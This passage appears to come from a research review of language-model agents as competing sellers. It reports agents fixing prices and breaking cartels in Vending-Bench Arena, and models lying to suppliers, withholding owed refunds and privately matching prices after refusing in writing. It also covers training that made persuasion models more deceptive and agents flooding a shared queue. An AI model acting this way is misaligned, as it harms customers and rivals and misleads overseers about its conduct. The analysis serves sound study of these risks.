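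Keppo and colleagues repeated their test with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with 5 runs per condition. They conclude that the pattern was the same, because mixed pairs again charged less than patient pairs. Profits followed a very different pattern. The table assumes that both sellers charge the average price.

| Pair of sellers | DeepSeek-R1, price | Profit gain (arithmetic) | GPT-5-mini, price | Profit gain (arithmetic) |
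|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 91% | 2.31 | 14% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 49% | 2.00 | 96% |
| One cannot see the rival's prices | 1.58 | 36% | 2.09 | 83% |
| Both impatient | 1.47 | 0% | 1.05 | −175% |

Two patient copies of GPT-5-mini charged so much that they lost most of the profit they could have shared. When a patient copy had an impatient partner, the price was lower and both sellers earned far more. That price was still just above the monopoly level, so the difference in patience did not restore competition here.

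The impatient pair's behaviour is harder to explain as strategic reasoning. Both sellers charged barely more than cost, though either could have more than tripled its current profit by raising only its own price to about 1.33. GPT-5-mini seems to have taken the instruction to ignore the future to mean that it should charge low prices.

### Prices the models bring with them

Lee's experiment with four-seller markets gives some of the clearest evidence of habit. It used the cheapest current model from each of four companies: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash, all with as little reasoning as the companies' settings allow. The demand formula is the same as before, but with four sellers the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Each run lasted 200 periods, and each agent received a record of the last 20 periods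 along with its own short plan and insight.

Before they had any sales to learn from, all 220 Gemini sellers across all runs charged exactly 3.00, and all 220 Claude sellers charged exactly 2.50. Both prices are well above the monopoly price, and nothing in the instructions pointed to them.

In 4 of the 20 runs with four Gemini sellers, prices stayed at the opening level of 3.00. Each seller then earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition, yet the agents described the situation in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. By the demand formula, a seller that cut its price to 1.80 would have earned about sixteen times as much in that period, but the agents did not calculate this.

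GPT-5 nano failed differently. In 14 of its 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2 without settling, and sellers earned less on average than they would have under competition. These runs hurt both customers and firms, so the agents did not achieve even the proxy objective of maximising their own profit.

Tran and Yu looked for pricing habits by changing the currency. If every amount of money is ten times larger, a strategic seller's price should also be ten times larger. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, instead priced well above the monopoly level in the original currency and at about the monopoly level in the new one, so it was partly responding to the numbers themselves. Fish and colleagues had also varied the currency, but they pooled the results.

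When all the sellers are copies of the same model, the effects of that model's habits are hard to separate from the effects of the sellers' similarity. Four Gemini sellers that open at 3.00 share a habit, so each sees three rivals apparently agreeing with its price. Researchers have to mix models to tell whether similarity matters.

### Rivals that are not copies

Keppo and colleagues first varied the size of the model. A patient DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters and one with 14 billion reached an average price of 1.78, almost the same as two large ones, but took about 458 periods instead of 195. Size made little difference to the price, but the two models belong to the same family and so may behave similarly in many ways.

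Replacing one seller with a trained Q-learner had a larger effect. In 10 runs, the sellers never settled within 1,000 periods, and the lower of their two final prices averaged 1.51 when the Q-learner's table was frozen and 1.58 when the Q-learner kept learning. Keppo and colleagues attribute this to incompatible algorithms, saying the Q-learner could not interpret the language model's attempts to cooperate. But Q-learners also charge low prices against other Q-learners they have not trained with, about 1.53 in the audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, so the unfamiliar partner may matter more than the difference in algorithm.

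Adding patient copies of DeepSeek-R1 also brought prices closer to the competitive level, but less than the reported figures suggest. Keppo and colleagues compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as more sellers enter, so the table instead compares each price with the competitive price for its own market.

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Share of the distance to monopoly (arithmetic) |
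|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 73% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 42% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 26% |

Three sellers reached the monopoly price exactly. With five, prices never settled, and the price given for them is the average of the lowest final price in each run. Keppo and colleagues describe that average as 3 percent above the competitive level, but it is 15 percent above the competitive price for five sellers.

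Lee varied which company's model the sellers used. In four markets, all the sellers used the same model. In six, two sellers used one company's model and two used another's, and one market included all four models. Lee ran each market 20 times.

| Sellers | Average price | Profit gain | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 |
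| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 35% | 1 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −4% | 3 |
| Two DeepSeek, two GPT | 1.55 | −11% | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 |

Markets that paired Gemini with Claude earned higher profits than markets of either model alone, which should not have happened if high prices depended on copies of the same model responding alike. Across all the runs, the average profit gain was 31 percent in mixed markets and 40 percent in unmixed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee also cites Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), who found that when firms chose quantities, pairs of models from different companies restricted competition about as much as pairs of the same model.

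The market with one of each model is the best evidence that variety can help. Its average price was close to competitive, and half of its runs ended near the competitive outcome. Customers kept about 94 percent of what they stood to lose from a move to monopoly pricing. This was the only mixed market whose difference from unmixed markets was still statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and only in one of two tests.

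Lee attributes the other differences mainly to the prices at which the models start and when they stop adjusting them, with similarity playing a smaller part. Gemini starts high, cuts its price for about 30 periods and then nearly stops responding. Claude also stops adjusting, but it starts lower. Prices in a market with Gemini therefore tend to settle at a high level, provided the other sellers also stop adjusting.

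### Who keeps the extra profit

In a mixed market, the model that keeps the price high earns less than a rival that slightly undercuts it. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. With prices six cents lower, the DeepSeek sellers had a profit gain of 87 percent, compared with 59 percent for the Gemini sellers. In markets with two models, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. In markets with one seller of each model, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

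The gap lasts because the leader rarely responds by cutting its price. After the first 30 periods, when a rival undercut a Gemini seller, that seller lowered its own price in the next period only 22 percent of the time. For Claude sellers, the figure was 18 percent. Lee compares this with price leadership among human firms, where one firm holds a high price and its followers sell more by charging slightly less.

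A leader that never punishes is easy to exploit, so its owner has a reason to replace it. Gemini's owners would have earned more with DeepSeek's pricing in that market, but if they had switched, all four sellers would have been DeepSeek and the gain would have been only 24 percent. A lawmaker would also struggle to decide whom to hold responsible, because the seller that raised the price gained less than the one that followed.

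### Training and tuning for profit

The models in these experiments were not trained on the markets they sold in. A firm could train its model there with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that were profitable. Tran and Yu trained Qwen3-0.6B this way, a very small model that at first charged several times the monopoly price and ignored its rival. The behaviour it learned depended on the rival it trained against.

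Against copies of itself, the model learned to charge about 0.50 more than cost, close to the competitive markup of 0.47. But it was applying a fixed markup rather than responding to competition. When the researchers multiplied all the money amounts by ten, the model still added 0.5 to a cost of 10, although the competitive markup was now 4.7.

Against a rival that copied its last price, the model learned to keep its price at about the monopoly level, because the rival matched every cut one period later. The model never learned to punish cuts itself. When the rival was programmed to undercut, the model learned to match the rival's cuts.

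Tran and Yu then paired each trained model with its own copy. Copies trained against the imitator and copies trained against the undercutter both reached a profit gain of 96 percent. In the imitator-trained pair, a seller could have profited by undercutting, since its partner would not have responded. In the undercutter-trained pair, the partner matched the cut, which made large cuts unprofitable but not cuts of up to 5 percent. This weak enforcement appeared in only four of nine training runs. Prices and profits alone would not have distinguished the two kinds of pair.

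The model never learned to answer undercutting with a long price war, although this would have deterred the rival and been profitable. It almost never tried one, so training had nothing to reinforce. Q-learners try every price many times, and they did learn this response, but slowly. Knowledge from training text lets a language model skip hundreds of thousands of periods of learning, but it also narrows what the model tries.

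A firm can also leave the model unchanged and improve its instructions. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, used a second language model to analyse records of several two-seller markets and rewrite the general advice given to both sellers. After three rounds, prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to its monopoly level (p = 0.03), but total profit did not change significantly. The advice was to keep stable discounts relative to each other and avoid identical prices, and it also worked in markets that had not been used to write it.

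Both sellers had the same adviser, which had access to both sets of records. This makes the experiment closer to competing landlords who share a recommender than to two firms that each tune their own software. Separate tuning might instead lead each seller to undercut the other, as DeepSeek did to Gemini.

### The connection between model and market

After choosing a model and its instructions, a firm must still decide how to connect the model to the market. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of doing this, including in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer and the competitive price is close to cost.

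In one arrangement, similar to that of Fish and colleagues, the model sees the full record of both sellers' prices and names one price every period. Two such sellers kept prices high even in this harsher market. In another, the model sees a summary of its own past profits and, every 25 periods, assigns a probability to each possible price. The software draws prices from these probabilities until the next update. Two such sellers moved towards the competitive price, because each failed attempt at a high price made high prices less likely over the next 25 periods. The two arrangements differ in several ways, so the comparison does not show which difference matters most.

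Bichler and colleagues paired a seller that named single prices with one that assigned probabilities to prices and could not see its rival's price. Prices in this market sometimes never settled. The first seller held a high price, and the second learned to stay just below it. The first then occasionally cut its price to win some sales before raising it again. This pattern could keep both sellers' prices above cost.

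Firms may have reason to adopt these models even where prices end up competitive. Simple bandit programs need between 100,000 and 10 million periods to reach competitive prices, and a language model can profit by undercutting them while they learn. This advantage largely disappears against programs that work out what every price would have earned. Having the model assign probabilities every 25 periods also takes far fewer calls than having it name a price every period, so a firm might choose this more competitive arrangement because it is cheaper to run.

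## Language-model businesses that can write to each other

Sellers that can exchange messages may propose a common high price instead of having to find one by watching each other. A promise doesn't change the payoffs, so in the two-seller market described at the start, a seller that has promised to charge 1.925 would still earn more in the next round by charging less. But a single exchange of messages can settle which of the many possible prices the sellers aim for. It also creates an explicit agreement, which is what competition law mostly targets.

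Most of the evidence on such agreements between language models comes from Vending-Bench Arena, a contest run by Andon Labs, a startup that tests how well AI agents run businesses.

### A year in the vending business

The Arena builds on the single-player test in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. A language model starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and pays a daily fee of $2 for the machine. It searches the internet for wholesalers, orders stock by email, fills the machine, sets prices and deals with customers who demand refunds. Some suppliers try to exploit it. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. A run lasts one simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, but it ends early if the model misses the daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

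In the published instructions, the agent's primary goal is to maximise its profits and bank balance, and it will be judged "solely" on that balance at the end of the year. Andon Labs says it clarified the scoring so that agents would know exactly what to optimise for.

In the Arena, several agents each run a machine at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send each other money, but Andon Labs scores each one on its own final balance. An agreement that raised every balance equally would improve each agent's score without changing its rank, so a price cartel is compatible with the proxy objective even though the agents are rivals.

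### One seller recruits three rivals

In the February 2026 round, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 competed against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Inc. quotes an email in which Opus 4.6 told one rival that it was already coordinating with "Owen Johnson", the name GPT-5.2 traded under. Claude World reports that Opus 4.6 recruited all three competitors. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the price of bottled water rose to $3, and Opus 4.6 wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!"

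Telling a rival that others have already joined is a sensible way to recruit it. In the earlier three-seller example for rental software, a seller that stays out while the other two coordinate earns 0.180, calculated from the prices and shares given there. If it joins and all three keep to the joint price, it earns 0.250. After joining, it could earn even more for a while by undercutting the other two, so the recruiter also has to worry about new members doing this.

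Opus 4.6 was an unreliable partner. It deliberately directed its competitors to expensive suppliers, denied this several simulated months later, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals that badly needed stock. All of this fits the instruction to maximise its own balance. An agreement on retail prices protects the margin on each sale, and a rival with higher costs has less room to undercut.

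In the single-player test, Opus 4.6 averaged $8,018 over five runs. Futurism reports a figure of just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro. The cartel is a single striking example, so it cannot show how often a model behaves this way.

### Nine cartels in twelve runs

In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, but less than earlier models had. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported an increase in the next model, Claude Fable 5. In five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 nevertheless finished behind both models.

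Andon Labs acknowledged that five games are few. If Fable 5's behaviour in them was a fluke, the difference between the models should shrink in further runs. In a separate internal business simulation that Andon Labs used, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. This difference is in the same direction but is not conclusive. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about one time in ten if both models were equally likely to form cartels. About two dozen runs of each model would probably confirm a gap of this size.

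Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, and the share of its emails that were about coordination was more than twice as high, which implies more than twelve times as many coordination emails. A model that contacts its rivals more often has more chances to form a cartel, so part of the difference between 9 and 4 may reflect how much the models communicate. Limiting both models to the same small number of emails would help to show how much.

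A count of cartels can also miss high prices. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes how Fable 5 refused a rival's invitation in writing while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. An investigator who read the emails would find a refusal, but customers might pay the same as under an agreement. This would be much like the silent pricing in the previous section, except that the agent also has a written record of declining.

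### Agents that know the customers are not real

A more basic doubt about these results is that the agents may collude because they know that nobody will be hurt, in which case their behaviour in the Arena may not carry over to a real shop. In its reasoning during one run, Fable 5 ruled out price fixing as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", then later considered proposing it to a rival as "market stabilization". On another occasion it reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation anyway.

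If this explanation is right, agents that regard their surroundings as simulated should break rules more freely, and the same agents should behave better when they believe the customers are real.

The evidence on the first prediction is mixed. Andon Labs often saw Fable 5 justify misconduct by pointing out that it was in a simulation, which fits the prediction. But Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it, which doesn't fit, because simulated fraud hurts nobody either. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect, since an observer would notice fraud more readily than tacit price coordination.

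Nobody has tested the second prediction on price fixing. A test would require agents that sell competing products to real customers, or a simulation that the agents cannot tell from reality. *Make Me a Million-Bench* describes a contest that Andon Labs runs with real businesses, but each agent invents its own business. One sells funeral programmes and another sells translations, so they have no common price to fix. Fifteen of these businesses had made 12 sales between them, and all were losing money.

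Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, has answered the objection. In an account by Inc. Russia, he argues that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, but nobody has shown that current models do. His reply is a reason not to dismiss the results, but it is not evidence that the models would behave the same way with real customers.

### A price floor of $2.15

In the July 2026 round, Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic competed against GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Inc. Russia reports that the agents knew their rivals were AI systems, but not which models, because each traded under a human name. They could send complaints to the site's management, which never acted on them.

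GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the first agreement. Drinks cost the sellers $1.50 a bottle, and nobody was to charge less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, Sol broke the agreement by cutting its price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales dropped to zero overnight, and the next day it charged $2.14 too. Sol then asked the management to fine or disqualify Opus 5.

A rough calculation shows why the agreement was fragile. Suppose customers always buy from the cheapest machine, equally priced machines split sales evenly, and a one-cent change does not affect how much people drink. At $2.15, each of the three sellers earns 65 cents on a third of the bottles, or 21.7 cents for every bottle sold at the site. If one seller alone drops to $2.14, it earns 64 cents on every bottle, nearly three times as much. If its rivals match that price the next day and all three keep it, each earns 21.3 cents per bottle sold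 at the site. The seller that cut its price would then take 127 days to lose what it gained on the first day.

Matching a price cut is therefore a weak deterrent when a one-cent cut can win the whole market. The threat of a lasting price war would be much stronger. If rivals answered any cut by selling at cost forever, then under the condition given at the start of the report, a seller with a daily discount factor above about 0.66 would not gain by undercutting. But the agents know when the year ends, and no threat of a later price war can deter a cut on the last day.

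At first, the breach lowered the price customers paid by only one cent from the agreed price, to $2.14. That was still about 43 percent above the wholesale price, so a broken agreement alone is not enough to conclude that competition has returned.

Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. It negotiated minimum prices and tried to divide the market by product type, while planning to undercut its partners on the most profitable items. It broke 11 agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3.

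Opus 5 also used trade to influence its rivals' prices. It began selling stock wholesale, offered discounts only to rivals that kept to the retail prices it preferred, and threatened those that refused with a price war. Fable 5 had planned to make a competitor dependent on it for wholesale stock so that it could dictate that competitor's prices. Both strategies resemble a punishment scheme more than anything the silent language models did, because a rival knows the reward and the penalty in advance. But agents may not carry out such threats, since Tran and Yu found that most agents that wrote about price wars never started one.

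### The same objective without a cartel

Since the agents' instructions reward only profit, the cartels could come from the instructions rather than the models. If so, any capable model should collude under the same instructions, and instructions that also mentioned the law or the customers should produce fewer cartels.

The first of these predictions has failed. GPT-5.5 declined every proposal in its five games with Fable 5. In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* reported four Arena games in which none of the three models colluded. Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, while its predecessor had joined cartels in every game. The instruction to maximise profit is therefore not enough to produce a cartel.

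The instruction to maximise profit may still be necessary. These rounds changed the models but kept profit as the goal, so they cannot show what a different instruction would do. Small changes in wording greatly changed the prices set by Fish and colleagues' sellers, which could not communicate, so announcing a fine for price fixing might also have an effect. Rerunning the July models with such a fine in their instructions would test this directly.

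The September models avoided cartels but still acted dishonestly to raise their balances at others' expense. Opus 5.5 once lied to a new supplier about what it had paid its previous distributor, understating the prices by about a fifth. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Grok 4.7 lied to both suppliers and rivals.

There is no sign in the earnings that collusion was profitable. The table compares each model's average balance when it ran a machine alone with its balance in the Arena. The July Arena figures come from TechFeed and are approximate. The table omits Kimi K3, which ended that round with about $3,200.

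| Model | Arena round | Balance alone | Balance in the Arena | Arena as a share of solo (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July, with cartels | $9,619 | $7,400 | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July, with cartels | $11,182 | $7,000 | 63% |
| GPT-6 Sol | September, no cartels | $14,428 | $10,530 | 73% |
| Grok 4.7 | September, no cartels | $10,537 | $7,930 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September, no cartels | $9,235 | $8,094 | 88% |

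The models that made agreements in July kept somewhat less of their solo earnings than the September models did, which suggests that the agreements did not protect profits well. This is a weak comparison, because the two rounds involved different models and the July sellers kept breaking their agreements. It is also little evidence of how competitive the September prices were, since sellers can match each other's prices without an agreement. The best comparison would be between games played by the same three models with and without email.

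### Anthropic's pricing game

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment that did vary whether the sellers could communicate. It used a Bertrand game, a market in which sellers compete by choosing prices. Three to eight agents took part, each told to maximise its own profit, and all paid the same wholesale price of 10.

When the agents had a private channel, they started colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent pointed out that they all had the same costs, so a price war would only destroy everyone's margin, and offered to coordinate which agent would serve which niche. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors. The sellers in Fish and colleagues' study could not communicate, so they had to find high prices by trial and error.

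Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents could still see a public board listing everyone's prices, and they matched each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices are weak evidence of it. In the textbook version of this game, customers all buy from the cheapest seller, so competing sellers with a cost of 10 would also charge the same price, at or just above 10. The level of the common price distinguishes collusion from competition, and Anthropic reports neither prices nor profits. It also does not say how many times it ran the game.

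The board could still have helped to keep prices high. When every price is public, rivals can see at once when a seller undercuts them. If they match the lower price before many customers switch, that seller gains almost nothing. German petrol stations publish their prices similarly. But the board would also show customers the prices, so hiding them would make it harder for customers to find the cheapest seller.

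Anthropic attributes the loss of competition to the agents' similarity. Agents that share a model, instructions and context tend to make the same choices, so none of them undercuts the rest. Similarity may matter when sellers cannot write to each other, but it cannot explain the July cartels, because those agents were three different models from three companies, and at least one of them proposed or joined a cartel in every game. Email lets dissimilar agents agree on a price they might not have reached independently.

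Collusion should also be harder to sustain with more sellers. If all customers buy from the cheapest seller and equal prices split the market evenly, the threat of a permanent price war can sustain a common price among three sellers only if their discount factor is at least about 0.67. With eight sellers, it must be at least about 0.88. Each member of a larger cartel has a smaller share of the market, so it gains more by undercutting the others and loses less if the agreement collapses. Anthropic's account does not separate small markets from large ones, so we can't tell from it whether agreements became harder to reach or less stable as sellers were added.

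### What the bank balance counts

Andon Labs designed its test to measure whether a model can run a business coherently for a long time, and used the final balance as a proxy. The proxy works to some extent, since the models at the top of its solo leaderboard tend to keep using their tools steadily all year and to find products at good prices. But a dollar gained from a price floor or an unpaid refund raises the balance as much as a dollar saved by finding a cheaper supplier.

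Refunds are the clearest example of this, because paying one always lowers the balance immediately. Claude World reports that Opus 4.6, in its end-of-year review, listed refund avoidance among its successful strategies and noted that it had saved hundreds of dollars. According to Inc. Russia, Opus 5 never lied to customers directly but deliberately ignored requests from people who were owed refunds. Customers affect the score only through what they spend. The balance doesn't show how much a cartel cost them, because measuring that would require comparing its prices with those the same machines would have charged under competition.

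The balance is also not quite the owner's profit, because it doesn't deduct the fees for using the model. A simulated year costs about $476 in fees with Opus 5.5 and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. The balance also leaves out the risk of a fine for price fixing, which a real owner would have to consider.

An agent's score is not enough to tell whether it took part in a cartel. Fable 5 proposed every cartel in its round and came last, while GPT-6 Sol won three of four games without joining any. Andon Labs detected the agreements by reading what the agents wrote. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* republishes only the average result of five solo runs, in which an agent has no rival to collude with.

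## Rivalry that harms outsiders or the rivals themselves

Cartels, and sellers that keep prices high without communicating, hurt customers by competing too little. Agents that compete hard can also do damage, and more competition would make that damage worse. A seller might win customers by misleading them, which harms people outside the competition. Agents can also put so much effort into getting ahead of each other that all of them are worse off.

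### Training a model to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to write texts that an audience would choose over others, and found that the models often became less truthful as they became more popular. The title refers to Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, about contests that push everyone to give up something they value.

El and Zou had two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to write persuasively but stay faithful to the source. Each task had 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing.

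GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played an audience of 20 fictional characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. For each source, the model being trained wrote two texts. Every character read both, wrote down some thoughts and picked one.

El and Zou then trained the model in one of two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they kept the text that most characters preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before it, and trained the model to make that output more likely. In text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each character had thought. Training with text feedback minimises

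L = −log π(m_w | a) − Σ log π(t_i | a, m_1, m_2)

where π is the probability that the model gives to a text, a is the source, m_1 and m_2 are the two outputs, m_w is the winning one and t_i is what character i thought. The sum runs over all 20 characters. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the first term. Neither term depends on whether the text is true. The characters could not penalise a false claim reliably either, because they saw the two texts but not the source.

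### How much more often the models misled

After the models were trained, GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, checked each text against its source. In campaign statements and social media posts, it looked for figures that were not in the source. For example, one trained model wrote that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed 80 people, but the figure in the article was at least 78. This check misses lies that contain no numbers, and it counts a correct figure from another source as false.

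The test for sales pitches was vaguer. GPT-4o judged whether a pitch recommended, justified or minimised conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive. In El and Zou's example, a pitch for a watch case praised its soft silicone, a material the product description never mentioned.

The table gives the results for text feedback. The win rate is how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model's text to the untrained model's, so 50 percent would mean training made no difference.

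| Task and model | Win rate (arithmetic) | Deceptive or false texts before training | After training | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | +40% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% | +27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% |

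El and Zou's abstract reports more striking pairs of figures, but some combine results from different models or training methods. It pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure is Llama's gain from rejection fine-tuning, which raised deception by only 5.7 percent, while the deception figure comes from text feedback. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain of 4.9 points in vote share with Qwen's 22.3 percent rise in disinformation. Only the social media figures, a gain of 7.5 points and a rise of 188.6 percent, come from a single trained model.

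Relative changes also look large when the starting rate is low. Llama's 14 percent increase in deceptive pitches amounts to about three more out of 1,024. When El and Zou ran the same check three times on the untrained model, the count varied from 18 to 26, so an increase of three could easily be chance. The evidence for a rise in Qwen's false social media posts is much stronger. The count rose from about 17 to 49, and the size of the increase barely changed between checks.

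El and Zou also counted populist phrases in campaign statements and encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts in social media posts. Across all their checks, both training methods increased the unwanted content in nine of the ten combinations of model and check. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and more accurate.

### Whether the falsehoods did the winning

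The false texts were too few to explain most of the models' gains in votes, customers or likes, although calling the result a bargain implies that the models gave up honesty in exchange for those gains. Qwen's trained version wrote about 3 more false posts in every 100 than before. Even if each of these had turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would explain only 3.1 of the 7.5 points it gained. For Llama's sales pitches, the same calculation gives at most 0.3 of 5.9 points. The audience must mostly have rewarded something else, unless GPT-4o missed a great many falsehoods.

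In some cases, harm also rose out of proportion to the competitive gain. With rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's sales pitches became 57 percent more likely to be deceptive, yet its win rate rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point. El and Zou report a strong correlation between popularity and harm in most combinations, but each correlation is based on only three versions of a model, one untrained and two trained.

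The link between gains and harm was weaker still with a second simulated audience. El and Zou replaced the fictional characters with short profiles giving age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a town or the country. Training usually improved the win rate more than it had with the characters. Deceptive pitches and populist language again increased on average, but invented figures in campaign statements did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. How much harm accompanies a given gain therefore depends on the audience.

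### Rivalry or approval

The training involved less rivalry than the word "competition" suggests, because both competing texts came from the same model. No model learned to respond to a competitor, and El and Zou did not train two models against each other over several rounds to see whether the falsehoods escalated.

A baseline with no rival would help to show whether the harm comes from rivalry or from training on the approval of people who cannot check the facts. Each simulated customer could read a single pitch and say whether to buy, and El and Zou could train the model on the pitches that sold. If that model became just as deceptive, training on approval would be the cause, and a monopolist would have the same problem. If deception rose only when customers compared two pitches, or rose further when two models trained against each other, rivalry would be the better explanation.

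Even if training for approval causes the harm, rivalry could explain why firms would train their models this way. In the sales task, both trained versions of Llama beat the untrained one by about 6 points. When the two trained versions met, they won 50.5 and 49.5 percent of the time. A firm that trains its model takes customers from a rival that doesn't, but if both train, each has about half the market again. Any extra deception remains, and neither firm can drop the training without losing customers. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as in the pricing example, except that customers now lose when both firms compete.

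El and Zou tested whether the gains carry over to people. They showed 49 pairs of pitches, one from the untrained model and one from the trained model, to 38 volunteers who passed attention checks. The volunteers preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent, close to the 55.9 percent found in simulation. El and Zou treat every choice as independent, although each person made about 24, so the result is less certain than they report.

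This test shows that simulated customers can predict which pitch people find more persuasive, but it provides little evidence about dishonesty, because at the measured rate only one or two of the 49 trained pitches would have been deceptive. The people in the test also bought nothing, so they could not return a product or leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication, which might reduce the harm.

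### A queue that everyone floods

The writers in El and Zou's contests could win by harming others, but agents that share a limited resource can harm themselves. This happened in another experiment from the Anthropic study that included the pricing game. Agents had to get jobs through a system that could handle only a limited number, and they had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up background programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

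Users tend to overuse a shared resource that nobody controls, because whoever takes more keeps the whole gain but shares the harm with everyone else. This could happen in a queue where ten agents share a server that can do 1,000 units of work a second. Answering a request takes 1 unit, even if the server rejects the job, and running a job takes 9. Every agent always has jobs waiting, and the server divides the accepted jobs in proportion to the number of requests each agent sends.

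If all ten agents send 10 requests a second, the server spends 100 units answering them and has 900 left, enough to run every job. Agent A can do better by sending more.

| Requests per second (arithmetic) | Jobs done for A | Jobs done for each other agent | All jobs done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sends 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 |
| A sends 20, the others 10 | 18.0 | 9.0 | 98.9 |
| Everyone sends 20 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 88.9 |
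| Everyone sends 90 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 11.1 |
| A sends 10, the others 90 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 20.0 |

A gains 8 jobs a second by doubling its requests, while the other nine agents lose about 1 each. Every other agent has the same incentive, and once they all send 20, each is worse off than at the start. Each can still gain by sending more, though, until all of them send 90. The server then spends nine tenths of its capacity answering requests, and an agent that sent more or fewer would get fewer jobs done. In general, n agents end up sending 1,000 × (1 − 1/n) requests between them, so the waste grows with the number of agents.

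Each agent here pursues its objective as well as it can, given what the others do, but gets about a ninth of what it could have had. This failure meets Manheim's definition, in which agents harm their own outcomes through what the others do. Unlike in his overfishing example, the harm does not depend on crossing a threshold, because each extra request wastes a little more capacity.

It is less clear how much the agents lost in the actual experiment, because Anthropic gives neither the system's capacity nor the number of jobs completed in a run with fewer requests. If the system could never have accepted more than 117 jobs, the agents wasted requests in the flood but lost no jobs.

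Anthropic attributes both the flood of requests and the matching prices in the pricing game to the agents' similarity. Similarity may explain how quickly the flood developed, but overuse doesn't require it. In the example, any agent with jobs to finish gains by sending more requests, whatever model it runs on.

Similar agents may all cooperate or all defect. They cooperated in the pricing game, but in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in the same study, agents that could talk to each other all settled on the same strategy and then defected together, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anyone deploying many copies of a model can expect them to act alike, but has to test which they will do.

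### Three agents, one codebase

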